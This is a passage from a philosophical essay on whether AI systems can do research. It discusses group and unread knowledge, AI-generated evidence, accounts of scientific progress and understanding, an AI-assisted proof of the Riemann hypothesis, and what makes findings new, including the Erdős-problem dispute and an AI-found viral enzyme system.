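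Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, give a more practical reason to take group knowledge seriously. They cite Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on the USS Palau, where each team member handled one piece of the information. On their reading, the crew as a whole knew where the ship was and steered it successfully, even though no single sailor knew its location.

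If the community is the knower, it is unclear whose confidence rose to 0.69 in the hospital example. Ross, in another review of *Knowing Science*, notes that Bird denies that scientific beliefs are degrees of confidence. Ross agrees that they are not individual scientists' degrees of confidence, but sees no reason why they could not be an expert community's. Bird also warns, in a passage Jhun quotes, that protecting "probabilistic coherence at all costs" is irrational in the way that conspiracy theorists' reasoning is. The calculation still shows how one piece of evidence bears on one hypothesis, but it would be a mistake to read it as a record of scientific belief.

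Lackey objects that knowledge should make it rational to act. If regulators approved a drug that was safe only because Dr. N.'s forgotten finding was true, they would have been lucky, and it would be odd to say that they acted on what science knew. Lackey compares the journal article to an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. Someone with the letter on their desk could find out about the crime but does not know about it yet.

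Povich replies that acting on knowledge differs from merely acting in line with it. People can do the second as well, when they say something they know but for an unrelated reason. Povich also thinks the letter is the wrong comparison, and that Dr. N.'s paper is more like a memory a person has not called to mind. That seems fair for Dr. N.'s paper, because people had read it and then forgotten it, as the comparison with memory requires. The comparison is much weaker for a result that nobody ever took in.

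### A result that nobody has read

Suppose the AI agent in the hospital's overnight search correctly finds that the drug protects bones and saves the result to a shared database, but nobody reads it. The search can still count as research, but on Takagi's account it has not yet given society any knowledge, because no person believes the result. If the agent can have beliefs, it may know something that people do not.

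For Popper, the file is objective knowledge as soon as it exists, provided that someone could in principle understand it. Bird's account requires more than access. If the hospital saves every pattern its agents report, true or false, no process has made the file's contents more likely to be true. Thorough checks by the agents might meet that requirement, but the community would still have to be set up to use what they find.

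Povich describes how science could use an unread result. One automated system searches old papers for results with adequate statistical support and passes them to a second system, which the community trusts. The second system recommends developing a particular drug, and an official clicks "approve" without hearing of the result behind the recommendation. The result helped cause the decision, so it is no longer luck that the two agree.

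Lackey describes a similar case in which 47 members of a United Nations commission each enter population data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this conclusion to *The New York Times*, though no member has seen it. Lackey doubts that the commission *did* this, any more than an automatic door acts when it opens. If the members had to vote on funding for Latino programmes, they would also have no reason to vote yes.

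Hiller and Randall answer that an ordinary vote is the wrong way to find out what such a group knows. The members could agree in advance to increase funding if the computer found a rising birth rate, and the finding would then guide what they did. Hiller and Randall think a group's devices can be part of how it knows things, as long as the whole arrangement works properly for the group's purposes. They also drop the requirement that members have access to the information. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* is more cautious, accepting that a group can know more than its members do but holding that all such knowledge depends on facts about individuals.

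The automated cases are persuasive because the result is used in a decision through a process that people set up and have reason to trust. No such process connects the overnight file to a decision. The file is more like Lackey's unopened letter than a forgotten memory, and it seems better to say that society could know about the drug than that it already does. If so, a laboratory whose agents generate findings faster than anyone can check or use them will add a great deal to Popper's third world but much less to what science knows.

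### Does the AI have to believe its results?

In all of these cases, people or institutions could gain knowledge from the agent's result whether or not the agent believes it. Similarly, we rely on a thermometer's reading without requiring the thermometer to believe it.

Human researchers do not always believe their conclusions either. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) argues that scientists may properly publish a paper whose main result they do not believe or consider justified. Philosophers who study ordinary assertion often hold that people should state only what they know, or at least have good reason to believe. Dang and Bright test what would happen if scientific papers had to follow such rules, and conclude that papers should not have to. If they are right, it would be unfair to reject an AI's result only because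 the AI has no beliefs, though someone still has to find out whether the result deserves belief.

In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn ask what such a result gives us. They start with IberianVoxel, a real system that completes broken pots from ancient Iberia as 3D models. One part of the system generates shapes, and another tries to tell them apart from scans of real pots. Archaeologists rated the reconstructions between good and very good. Khosrowi and Finn then imagine a more powerful system called AlphaPot, which did well when its makers tested it on broken pots whose original shapes they knew. An archaeologist now gives it fragments of a pot that nobody alive has seen whole, and it produces a complete shape, detailed enough for an expert to work out when and where the pot was made.

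The archaeologist could treat this shape as a hypothesis and look for evidence that the pot really looked like that. Or she could treat it as evidence that two communities traded with each other. Khosrowi and Finn point out that a simple Bayesian test is too easy to pass, since almost any decent reconstruction raises the probability of some hypothesis. They instead compare the reconstruction with evidence that archaeologists already accept, such as a similar intact pot from the same layer of soil, or an expert's opinion.

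Sceptics about computer simulation say a program can only work out what its inputs already imply. The philosopher Wendy Parker accepts this but argues that the output can still be "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who has never seen AlphaPot's training scans, or could not interpret them, can learn something new about the pot from the program's output.

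Khosrowi and Finn suggest that generative AI may go further than a climate simulation. The simulation uses equations that scientists already have, but nobody has equations for the style of Iberian pottery, so a generative system must extract a pattern from scans of the pottery. Some philosophers think that a pattern exists only once someone or something has picked it out and represented it. If they are right, the system can produce what Khosrowi and Finn call "synthetic evidence", which was not already in the data. If patterns exist whether or not anyone finds them, the output looks more like Parker's higher-order evidence.

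We can leave that dispute open and still accept that AI can give people new knowledge. The axioms of geometry already imply every theorem, but people still learn something when someone proves one. The practical danger is counting the same evidence twice. An archaeologist who supports AlphaPot's reconstruction by pointing to intact pots from its training data does not have two independent results. Those pots should raise her confidence less than the second hospital's records did, whatever we call the evidence.

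AlphaPot's record on pots of known shape can justify believing its reconstruction of a new pot, but only if that pot is similar enough to the test pots. It might reconstruct a vessel from an unusual workshop incorrectly. Khosrowi and Finn list reasons why a well-made system might deserve trust, including that it is sensitive to subtle patterns and that people can rerun it with altered inputs to see what changes. They add that such strengths can become weaknesses. A system that is relatively free from existing theory, for example, may avoid old prejudices but also use information that an expert would have good reason to ignore. They see a real risk that projects using language models to imitate the voices of people from the past will produce bogus science with little effort.

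Their argument does not require the system to believe anything, and they caution against taking words like "recognising" to mean that it literally has mental states. The archaeologist's knowledge depends on whether the output gives her good reason to believe something true. Whether a system without beliefs can *attempt* to find something out is a separate question.

### Could a machine invent a new way to justify beliefs?

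So far, people have decided what counts as good evidence. Takagi asks whether a machine could invent its own methods of justification, as people once invented statistical hypothesis testing. Takagi concedes that nobody can prove that our current methods always lead to the truth, though they have a good record. Nobody has proved that they are the best possible methods either, so better ones may exist, and a machine without human cognitive limits might find them. Takagi also suggests that machines could do this autonomously, because judging whether a method leads to the truth does not essentially require human values.

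That last point is too optimistic. The epidemiologist's test gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. Suppose a machine invents a stricter test, for which the figures are 0.6 and 0.1. Starting from a confidence of 0.20, the two tests compare as follows:

| Test | Confidence after a positive result | Confidence after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
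| Original (0.9 and 0.3) | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Stricter (0.6 and 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A positive result from the stricter test is more convincing, but a negative result from the original test does more to rule the hypothesis out. Which test is better depends on whether people care more about missing a useful drug or about spending years on a useless one. Takagi seems to recognise part of this problem, writing in the same discussion that a machine would have to deal with value judgements about what justification is and how well it works.

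People would also have to check the machine's method before relying on it. In archaeology, they can break a pot, scan the pieces and compare the machine's reconstruction with the original, even if they cannot follow how the machine produced it. Checking is much harder when nobody has another way to get the answer, as with the causes of an ancient migration. People would then have to rely on how well the method has done on questions they can already answer, and on their reasons for thinking the new question is similar enough. These checks would not settle whether research should also give people understanding.

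## Is new knowledge enough if nobody understands it?

An archaeologist could have excellent reasons to trust AlphaPot's reconstruction of a pot without knowing why the potters made it that way. Whether this matters depends on what research is for. Philosophers have mostly debated this by asking what has to improve for a science to make progress. Their answers differ on how much an AI achieves when it produces a correct result that nobody can explain.

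### Four accounts of scientific progress

Suppose the hospital's agent has found that a blood-pressure drug protects bones, and good trials have confirmed it, but nobody knows how the drug does it.

Bird argued in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. His best argument is that beliefs can be true by luck. A community might form its beliefs by a hopeless method, such as astrology, and happen to be right. If progress meant having more true beliefs, these lucky guesses would be progress, and dropping them after discovering that the method was worthless would be a step back, which seems the wrong way round. On Bird's account, the agent's work succeeds once the scientific community knows that the drug protects bones, whether or not anyone can explain why it does.

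The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto holds that science progresses when its theories come closer to the truth. This fits the history of physics well. Newton's mechanics gives wrong answers for objects moving near the speed of light, so it is strictly false and nobody could know it, yet it was a huge improvement on what came before. Bird can reply that physicists did know that Newton's laws were approximately true. For Niiniluoto, an AI's result can be false and still count as success. If doctors had assumed that the drug did nothing for bones and the agent estimated that it cuts fractures by 25%, the estimate would be progress even if the true figure were 20%.

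In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan measured progress by the problems that science solves. He argued that scientists cannot compare their theories with the truth directly, but they can tell whether a theory solves a problem. Laudan did not require the theory to be true, and Bird objects that some problems aren't real. Medieval scholars believed that goat's blood could split diamonds, and on Laudan's account a theory that explained why would have been progress. The agent's finding would count as a success for Laudan if it explained something that had puzzled doctors, such as an unexpectedly low fracture rate in one group of patients. It would also give them the new problem of how the drug works.

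Finnur Dellsén's *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016) argues that science progresses when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. His main example is Einstein's 1905 explanation that tiny particles in water jiggle because water molecules keep hitting them. Some leading scientists still doubted that molecules existed. Dellsén argues that the explanation was progress even though Einstein's assumptions did not yet have enough support to count as knowledge. By this standard, the agent's finding is a modest success because it helps doctors predict fractures, and an explanation of how the drug works would be a bigger one.

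Einstein's explanation and the unexplained drug finding both seem like improvements, so knowledge and understanding both seem to matter. For most of the history of science, choosing between them made little practical difference, because the people who found a result usually had some idea of why it held. AI makes it much easier to have either knowledge or understanding without the other.

### What it takes to understand something

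Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. It would revolutionise technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Scientists could learn a lot by questioning it, because they could test any theory against it without running experiments. But somebody would still have to come up with the theories without its help.

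Many philosophers of the early twentieth century left understanding out of their theories of science because they considered it a matter of psychology. In 2005 Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion that depends on what scientists can do. On their view, people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible if scientists can "qualitatively recognize characteristic consequences" of it without doing exact calculations. For example, a gas consists of moving molecules, and heating it makes them move faster. Anyone who grasps this can see, without calculating, that heating a gas in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

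The criterion also separates the two stages of the hospital example. Suppose researchers find that the drug makes the kidneys retain calcium, as some real blood-pressure drugs do. A doctor could then guess that the drug also makes kidney stones less common, since most stones contain calcium from the urine. The doctor would not have guessed this from the finding about fractures alone.

Intelligibility depends partly on who is using the theory, because one that is opaque to a student may be easy for an expert to use. The physicist Iulia Georgescu makes this point in *Science Needs Scientists*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, and gives quantum mechanics as an example of a theory that is very effective but not particularly intelligible. That example seems to conflict with the criterion, because physicists can often foresee how an experiment will turn out without a full calculation, even though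 they disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, favour a more social conception of understanding, which includes being able to describe a system so that other people can reconstruct it in their own minds. Astronomers can run simulations that closely reproduce real galaxies, but they also need to know which features matter and why, and to be able to explain this to each other.

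### Two outcomes in one research group

Mario Krenn's research group writes programs that design physics experiments, and the physicists can check with separate software that a design works. In 2017 the group reported a new way to entangle photons, so that measurements on one are linked to measurements on another. The idea came from a computer's design, and the physicists worked out that it relied on overlapping the photons' paths so that nothing could reveal which source had produced them. Krenn and Champion report that understanding such a design usually takes weeks.

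The group wanted to learn from its programs faster, but realised that it could not say what understanding was. It built on de Regt's answer to develop Theseus, a 2021 algorithm that represents an experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes whatever the design does not need. One Theseus design produced "heralded" entanglement, in which a separate signal shows that the entangled photons are ready. The design was for qubits, which have two basic states, but the physicists immediately saw why it worked and extended it to systems with more states. De Regt's account would lead us to expect this of people who understand something.

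The group's work on gravitational-wave detectors turned out differently. These instruments measure tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions between neutron stars. Hundreds of researchers had developed the existing designs over 20 to 30 years. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to find more than a dozen new designs that are, in theory, more sensitive. After half a year of analysis, the three could calculate what the designs would do, by hand or with software, but could not explain why the designs worked.

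Both projects succeeded by Bird's standard, since physicists now know of better designs, but the detector project has achieved much less so far by Dellsén's. The difference could also matter in practice, because an engineer who had to adapt a detector to a smaller site would have no principle to work from and might have to run the search again.

Krenn and Champion argue that if a machine's solution beats the best human designs, it must contain new ideas that people can learn from. That may be too optimistic, because a design could outperform them through hundreds of small adjustments with no general idea behind them. There would then be little to understand beyond the calculation itself.

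### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof so thoroughly that almost no doubt remains that the result is true. This makes it easier to see what understanding would add.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected pattern. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion, and a standard formula overestimates the count by about 1,700. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting primes up to any number can never grow much faster than that number's square root, which is about 31,600 for one billion. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that hundreds of published results assume the hypothesis.

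On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed the proof. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic posted a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length.

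Alpöge did not publish the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. He first explained that doing so would take more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages.

All those results that assumed the hypothesis became theorems at once, which was an enormous gain in knowledge, but the gain in understanding was small at first. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Two days after the release, Marcus (2026) observed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that nobody had yet drawn any general lessons about how to do mathematics.

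Mathematicians have since learned something about what the proof contains. Alpöge traces an early step to an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. In a preliminary review, the mathematician Terence Tao found that the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of ideas connecting number theory to other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it contained basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. These remarks identify the mathematics used in the proof but don't explain why the proof works.

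They also know the overall strategy. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page exposition, which Claude and two other AI systems wrote at his direction, and then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. The proof bounds one large quantity from above and from below. Comparing the bounds cancels most of that quantity, so nobody has to calculate it. What remains limits the error in counting primes. The upper bound comes from a long chain of similar steps. The benefit grows in proportion to the chain's length, but the loss from controlling errors grows with its square. Choosing the length that best balances the two produces the square root in the hypothesis.

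A reader who follows this can see, without redoing any algebra, that a faster-growing cost would have given a weaker result. That is a small piece of understanding by de Regt and Dieks's standard. It does not explain why the two bounds hold, which takes most of the difficult mathematics.

Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to families of other number systems, though its result still assumes three published theorems. Applying an idea to a new case is normally good evidence of understanding, but McBurnett notes that AI did much of the work behind the follow-up projects, so the extension is weak evidence that *people* understand the proof.

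De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share its ideas. One of their reasons is that a traditional proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through it alone. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code. But anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checkers, and hundreds of other theorems depend on this one, so "empty" is too harsh. They are right that mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee that the theorem is true. The checkers had settled this proof's correctness ten days before the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge on 1 December, yet hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

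AI proofs do not have to be this obscure. Human experts have already made sense of an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same problem, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### Illusions of understanding

Buzzard and Krenn's group knew what they did not understand. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett are more worried about scientists who don't. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), they describe three ways in which AI could mislead the people who rely on it:

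- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon in more depth than they do, because they mistake what the AI can do for their own understanding.
- They may think they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
- They may think an AI has no point of view, although it reflects the views of its makers and the data they used.

Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists could produce more while understanding less. The detector search shows how the second illusion might arise. A physicist could easily conclude that the program had searched every possible detector, when it had searched only those its makers had enabled it to represent.

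Their warning is partly supported by older psychology research. In one set of experiments, people thought they understood everyday devices such as zips quite well, but rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how the devices work. Messeri and Crockett give good reasons to look for the same mistake among scientists who use AI, but they did not measure how common it is.

The risk is probably greatest when an AI's explanation is easy to read. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account of the Riemann proof. A mathematician could finish it feeling they had followed everything. Adriazola guards against this by stating exactly which steps are taken on trust.

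### Can understanding come later, or from a machine?

One reply to these worries is that people often understand a result long after they first obtain it. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, with a gap in it, that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. Attitudes to what counts as understanding can also change. Ting and colleagues recall that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed simulation work as not real theory, but that most now accept simulations as a legitimate part of the field.

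This is a good reason not to make understanding a condition of discovery. Otherwise, whether Alpöge and Claude made a discovery in 2026 might depend on what other mathematicians work out in 2030. Fayyad and colleagues' definition avoids most of this trouble because it requires only that patterns be "ultimately understandable". In Dellsén's revised account, science progresses when it makes public the information people need to understand more. The Lean files might already meet that standard, if people can extract the ideas from them.

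Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a correct and readable proof contributes little until other mathematicians have absorbed it into their own work. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, mathematicians find a result's "right proof rather than its first proof" and connect it to related results. Tao considers this the slowest stage and the one where AI can help least. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open questions, so solutions could accumulate faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

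Another reply is that the machine may already understand its result. De Regt and Dieks's criterion refers to scientists but does not obviously require them to be human. One reader of Georgescu's essay asked what human scientists have that a further layer of AI, built to apply discoveries fruitfully, would lack. Georgescu does not answer this in the essay. But the criterion is awkward to apply to a computer, because everything a computer does is a calculation, so it is hard to say when it has recognised a consequence without calculating it.

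Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that no current or near-future algorithm can have the practical kind of understanding, which consists of skills that someone has learned, uses intentionally and deserves praise for developing. Stuart counts spotting a tumour in an X-ray as a skill, but sight as only an ability. An AI model also acquires its abilities through training, so Stuart's conclusion depends heavily on the claims about intention and praise. These matter for deciding who deserves credit for a discovery, but not for judging whether a system can foresee what a theory implies. A machine that understood its results but could not explain them would still leave people in roughly the same position as the oracle did.

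For this reason Krenn and Champion want to build a "Teacher AI". Much research on explaining AI tries to reveal how a system reaches its decisions. Krenn and Champion point out that people learn from one another without examining each other's neurons, and suggest that machines could teach us the same way. Their teacher would answer questions, draw diagrams, run physics simulations, find new examples of the same idea, and set exercises to track what a student has learned.

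Krenn had already helped turn this into a test of whether a machine understands. A student learns a theory from a human or machine teacher, and a referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee can find no difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher passes. The test needs people at every stage, so researchers cannot run it on a large scale. It could also fail a machine whose ideas are too complicated for any human student.

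Krenn and Champion knew of no practical effort to build such a teacher. The AI-written guides to the Riemann proof are a start, but Tao describes AI's record at exposition as "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. The exercises may be the most important part of the proposal, because a fluent explanation can give students the illusion that Messeri and Crockett describe, and an unfamiliar problem is a good way to check for it.

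## New to whom, and why must research be new?

By Takagi's definition, knowledge must be new to a society to count as new. A machine that explains its result well and sets good exercises on it has not produced new knowledge if people already knew the result. Takagi therefore warns that an AI that copies scientists' methods may uncover only what is unknown to itself. "Unknown" always means unknown to someone, and scientists developed those methods to find out what the people using them don't know.

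A pupil who times a swinging pendulum can find out that its period depends on its length and hardly at all on its weight. She has experimented properly, but she could not learn by repeating the experiment that Galileo discovered this 400 years before her. Human researchers learn what is already known from supervisors, colleagues and years of reading. BACON had no such help, so it could not tell an old law from a new one. A language model is better placed, since its makers train it on much of what people have published. But it may not recall a particular paper, or recognise that the paper answers the question, and it normally has no access to unpublished work.

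### New to one mind and new in history

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew the standard distinction in her book *The Creative Mind*. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is historically creative if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. Boden also required creative ideas to be surprising and valuable, but the distinction works just as well for knowledge.

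Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, follows Boden in treating historical novelty as a special case of psychological novelty, because nobody can be the first in history to learn something they already knew. Champion applies this to any learning system, whether a person, a machine or a team of both. A system that makes historic discoveries must therefore be able to learn what is new to it, but that ability isn't enough. BACON, for example, recovered laws that were new to it but already known to people.

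Most decisions about research use a standard between new to one person and new to everyone in history. A firm may be satisfied with a process that is new to the firm, although the Frascati Manual also requires that the firm's industry isn't already using the process. A journal may accept a result that is new to its field. In 1994, Mary Tai published a method in *Diabetes Care* for estimating the area under a curve of blood-sugar readings by dividing it into rectangles and triangles. Readers soon pointed out that this was the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. Babylonian astronomers used a version of it to track Jupiter more than 2,000 years ago.

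Borrowing a method from another field can still produce new knowledge. If Tai had been the first to measure how accurate the trapezoidal rule is on real blood-sugar curves, that result would have been new to everyone, including mathematicians. Reviewers who know only one field can easily fail to tell whether a result is new to everyone or only to their field, and so can a program that searches only one field's journals.

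Takagi's own standard, novelty to humanity at large, is ambiguous. Humanity might know something if any living person knows it, if it is in the public record, or if the experts who need it know it. Usually either all three conditions hold or none do. When they differ, which one matters depends on why we want research to be new.

### Adding to the shared stock

The simplest reason to require that research be new is that it is supposed to add to a shared stock of knowledge, and a second copy of something adds nothing. The strongest objection is replication. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. It found statistically significant effects in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Psychologists learned a great deal from this about which findings to trust, so it would be strange to say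 that the replications weren't research.

Takagi's account offers a good explanation of how replication can produce new knowledge, though Takagi doesn't apply it to replication. On that account, something is unknown if nobody believes it or if people believe it without justification. A claim can therefore be in every textbook and still be unknown. Repeating the experiment can supply the missing justification or show that there was never much.

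The hospital example shows how much a repeat can add. The epidemiologist's first two positive results raised her confidence from 0.20 to 0.43 and then to 0.69. If further independent tests with the same error rates also came out positive, her confidence would rise to 0.87, then 0.95, then 0.98. The second test added slightly more than the first, but the fifth would add only about three percentage points and a twentieth almost nothing. So we can require research to be new and still count the replication of a doubtful result, while excluding a chemistry class's repeat of a textbook experiment. There is no sharp line between the two, and people who disagree about how doubtful a result was will disagree about whether repeating it was research.

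Forgotten results raise a different problem. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866. In one of them he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of almost three to one, and he worked out a theory of inheritance that explained the ratio. Only a few authors cited the paper over the next 34 years, and biologists largely failed to see what it meant. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published similar results and drew attention to Mendel's.

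De Vries and Correns added little to the shared stock of knowledge if that means whatever sits on library shelves, but a great deal if it means what biologists can use. The second meaning fits what happened much better, since genetics as a field dates from 1900. Bird's account would not easily explain this, because scientists could have found Mendel's paper all along. Povich's comparison with a forgotten memory doesn't help much either, since most of Mendel's readers never took in the idea.

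### Paying for knowledge once

Economists have a second reason to require novelty. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, treat knowledge as a good that any number of people can use at once without using it up. Once somebody has proved a theorem, everyone can use it, so paying a second mathematician to prove it from scratch is a waste.

This assumes that the second mathematician can easily get the first proof, but existing knowledge is often hard to get. Dasgupta and David themselves stress that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it as a skill and haven't written it down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them managed it from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

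Secrecy is a more serious problem. Companies keep many findings as trade secrets, and government agencies also withhold findings. In one of the best-documented cases, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical way in 1973 for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977 and published it. The method became a foundation of secure communication on the internet. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

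The MIT team's work was worthwhile even though a few officials in England already had the answer. The economist's test is whether the people who could use the knowledge can get it. Dasgupta and David similarly think that science and technology differ less in their methods than in their rules about disclosure, since scientists gain by publishing and companies often gain by keeping their findings secret. Cocks had done research and made a discovery, but it benefited no one outside GCHQ and its partners while they kept it secret.

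AI could weaken the economic argument in another way. Suppose an agent can prove a minor theorem again in two minutes, while finding the existing proof would take ten. Proving it again saves time, so it isn't wasteful, but it still doesn't produce new knowledge. The economic argument explains why people have usually cared about novelty, but it can't be the whole reason research must be new, or the definition of research would change with the price of computing.

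### Rewarding only the first

Scientists also credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was only days behind. The sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, noticed that otherwise modest scientists fought bitterly over who came first. He thought the way scientists are rewarded explained this better than vanity did. Scientists value originality above almost everything else and reward it with recognition, so a scientist who loses a priority dispute loses most of the reward for the work.

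Philosophers have argued that the rule, though it looks harsh, gives scientists a reason to spread out across different methods. Suppose ten teams want to solve the same problem and can choose between two methods. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 30% chance, and these chances don't depend on each other or on how many teams try each method. If both methods work, each is equally likely to succeed first.

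Suppose every team that solves the problem gets full credit, however late. Because 60% is better than 30%, all ten teams will choose A, and the problem will have a 60% chance of being solved.

Now suppose only the first team gets any credit, and teams using the same method are equally likely to be first. If all ten choose A, each has a 6% chance of winning. A team that switches to B wins if B works and A doesn't, with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or if both work and B is faster, with probability 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.09. Switching therefore raises its chance from 6% to 21%. Other teams will follow until nobody gains by moving, which happens with seven teams on A and three on B. The chance that somebody solves the problem is now 72%, though nobody told the teams which method to use.

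Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the rule suits science because a second success on the same problem usually brings society little extra benefit. Where that is false, the rule works badly, as it did in psychology before 2015. Replications would have been very informative but brought little credit, so few people attempted them. The rule also leaves plenty of duplication. In the ten-team example, one team on each method would have done just as well.

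Simultaneous discovery is a harder objection to building the rule into the definition of research. Merton reported in 1961 that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries made independently by two or more people, of which 179 had exactly two discoverers. He suspected that the true number of such independent discoveries was far higher, since many scientists drop a project when somebody else publishes first. If only the work published first were research, whether a scientist had done research could depend on what a stranger published the day after the work was done.

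The priority rule is better understood as a way of rewarding discoveries. Work counts as research if the team was trying to find out something that, as far as it could reasonably tell, its field did not already know. A team that comes second meets this condition, as the MIT team did, but a team that never looked at the literature may not.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Many readers took this to mean that the model had proved ten new theorems.

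Bloom replied that Weil's post was a dramatic misrepresentation. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature. Weil deleted the post. A few days earlier, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had described a similar result accurately. He said GPT-5 had "solved" one of the problems by finding that someone had solved it about 20 years before.

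The dispute was over whose knowledge the word "open" referred to. Weil's post implied that the answers were new to mathematics. The website recorded what one careful mathematician, Bloom, knew, so the answers were new to him and to anyone who had relied on his list, but not to the people who had written the papers. Once Bloom explained what his label meant, very little disagreement remained.

The search was still valuable, because the relevant papers can be very hard to find. An author may solve an Erdős problem in passing, describe it in different terms or never mention Erdős. The search could have saved someone a year of work on one of the ten problems. But the model had passed on knowledge that other people had produced, whereas Arrowsmith used published papers to find a link that none of them had stated.

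This mistake was easy to catch because the answers were references to existing papers, so they couldn't be new to mathematics. It would have been harder to catch if GPT-5 had written out the proofs with no references. The proofs would have been psychologically new if GPT-5 had worked them out for itself, but not if it was repeating something from its training data. They wouldn't have been historically new in either case. AI systems have since solved many problems that really were open, so the episode is a poor guide to what they can do now, but anyone who claims that an AI has solved an open problem still has to check whether the solution already existed.

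### A repeating pattern in viruses

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI had found something new in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The AI agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), they worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, on a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. They collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

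While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one AI agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. According to Constantin, the agent then counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any system already described, and looked for earlier papers before reporting the find. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the result a novel family and name it ART. They point out that ordinary search programs sort genes by features that people have chosen in advance, and so miss oddities that nobody thought to look for.

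An ART system consists of an enzyme, a partner gene and a long array of repeats, and its function is still unknown. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim to be first concerns the array and the partner gene.

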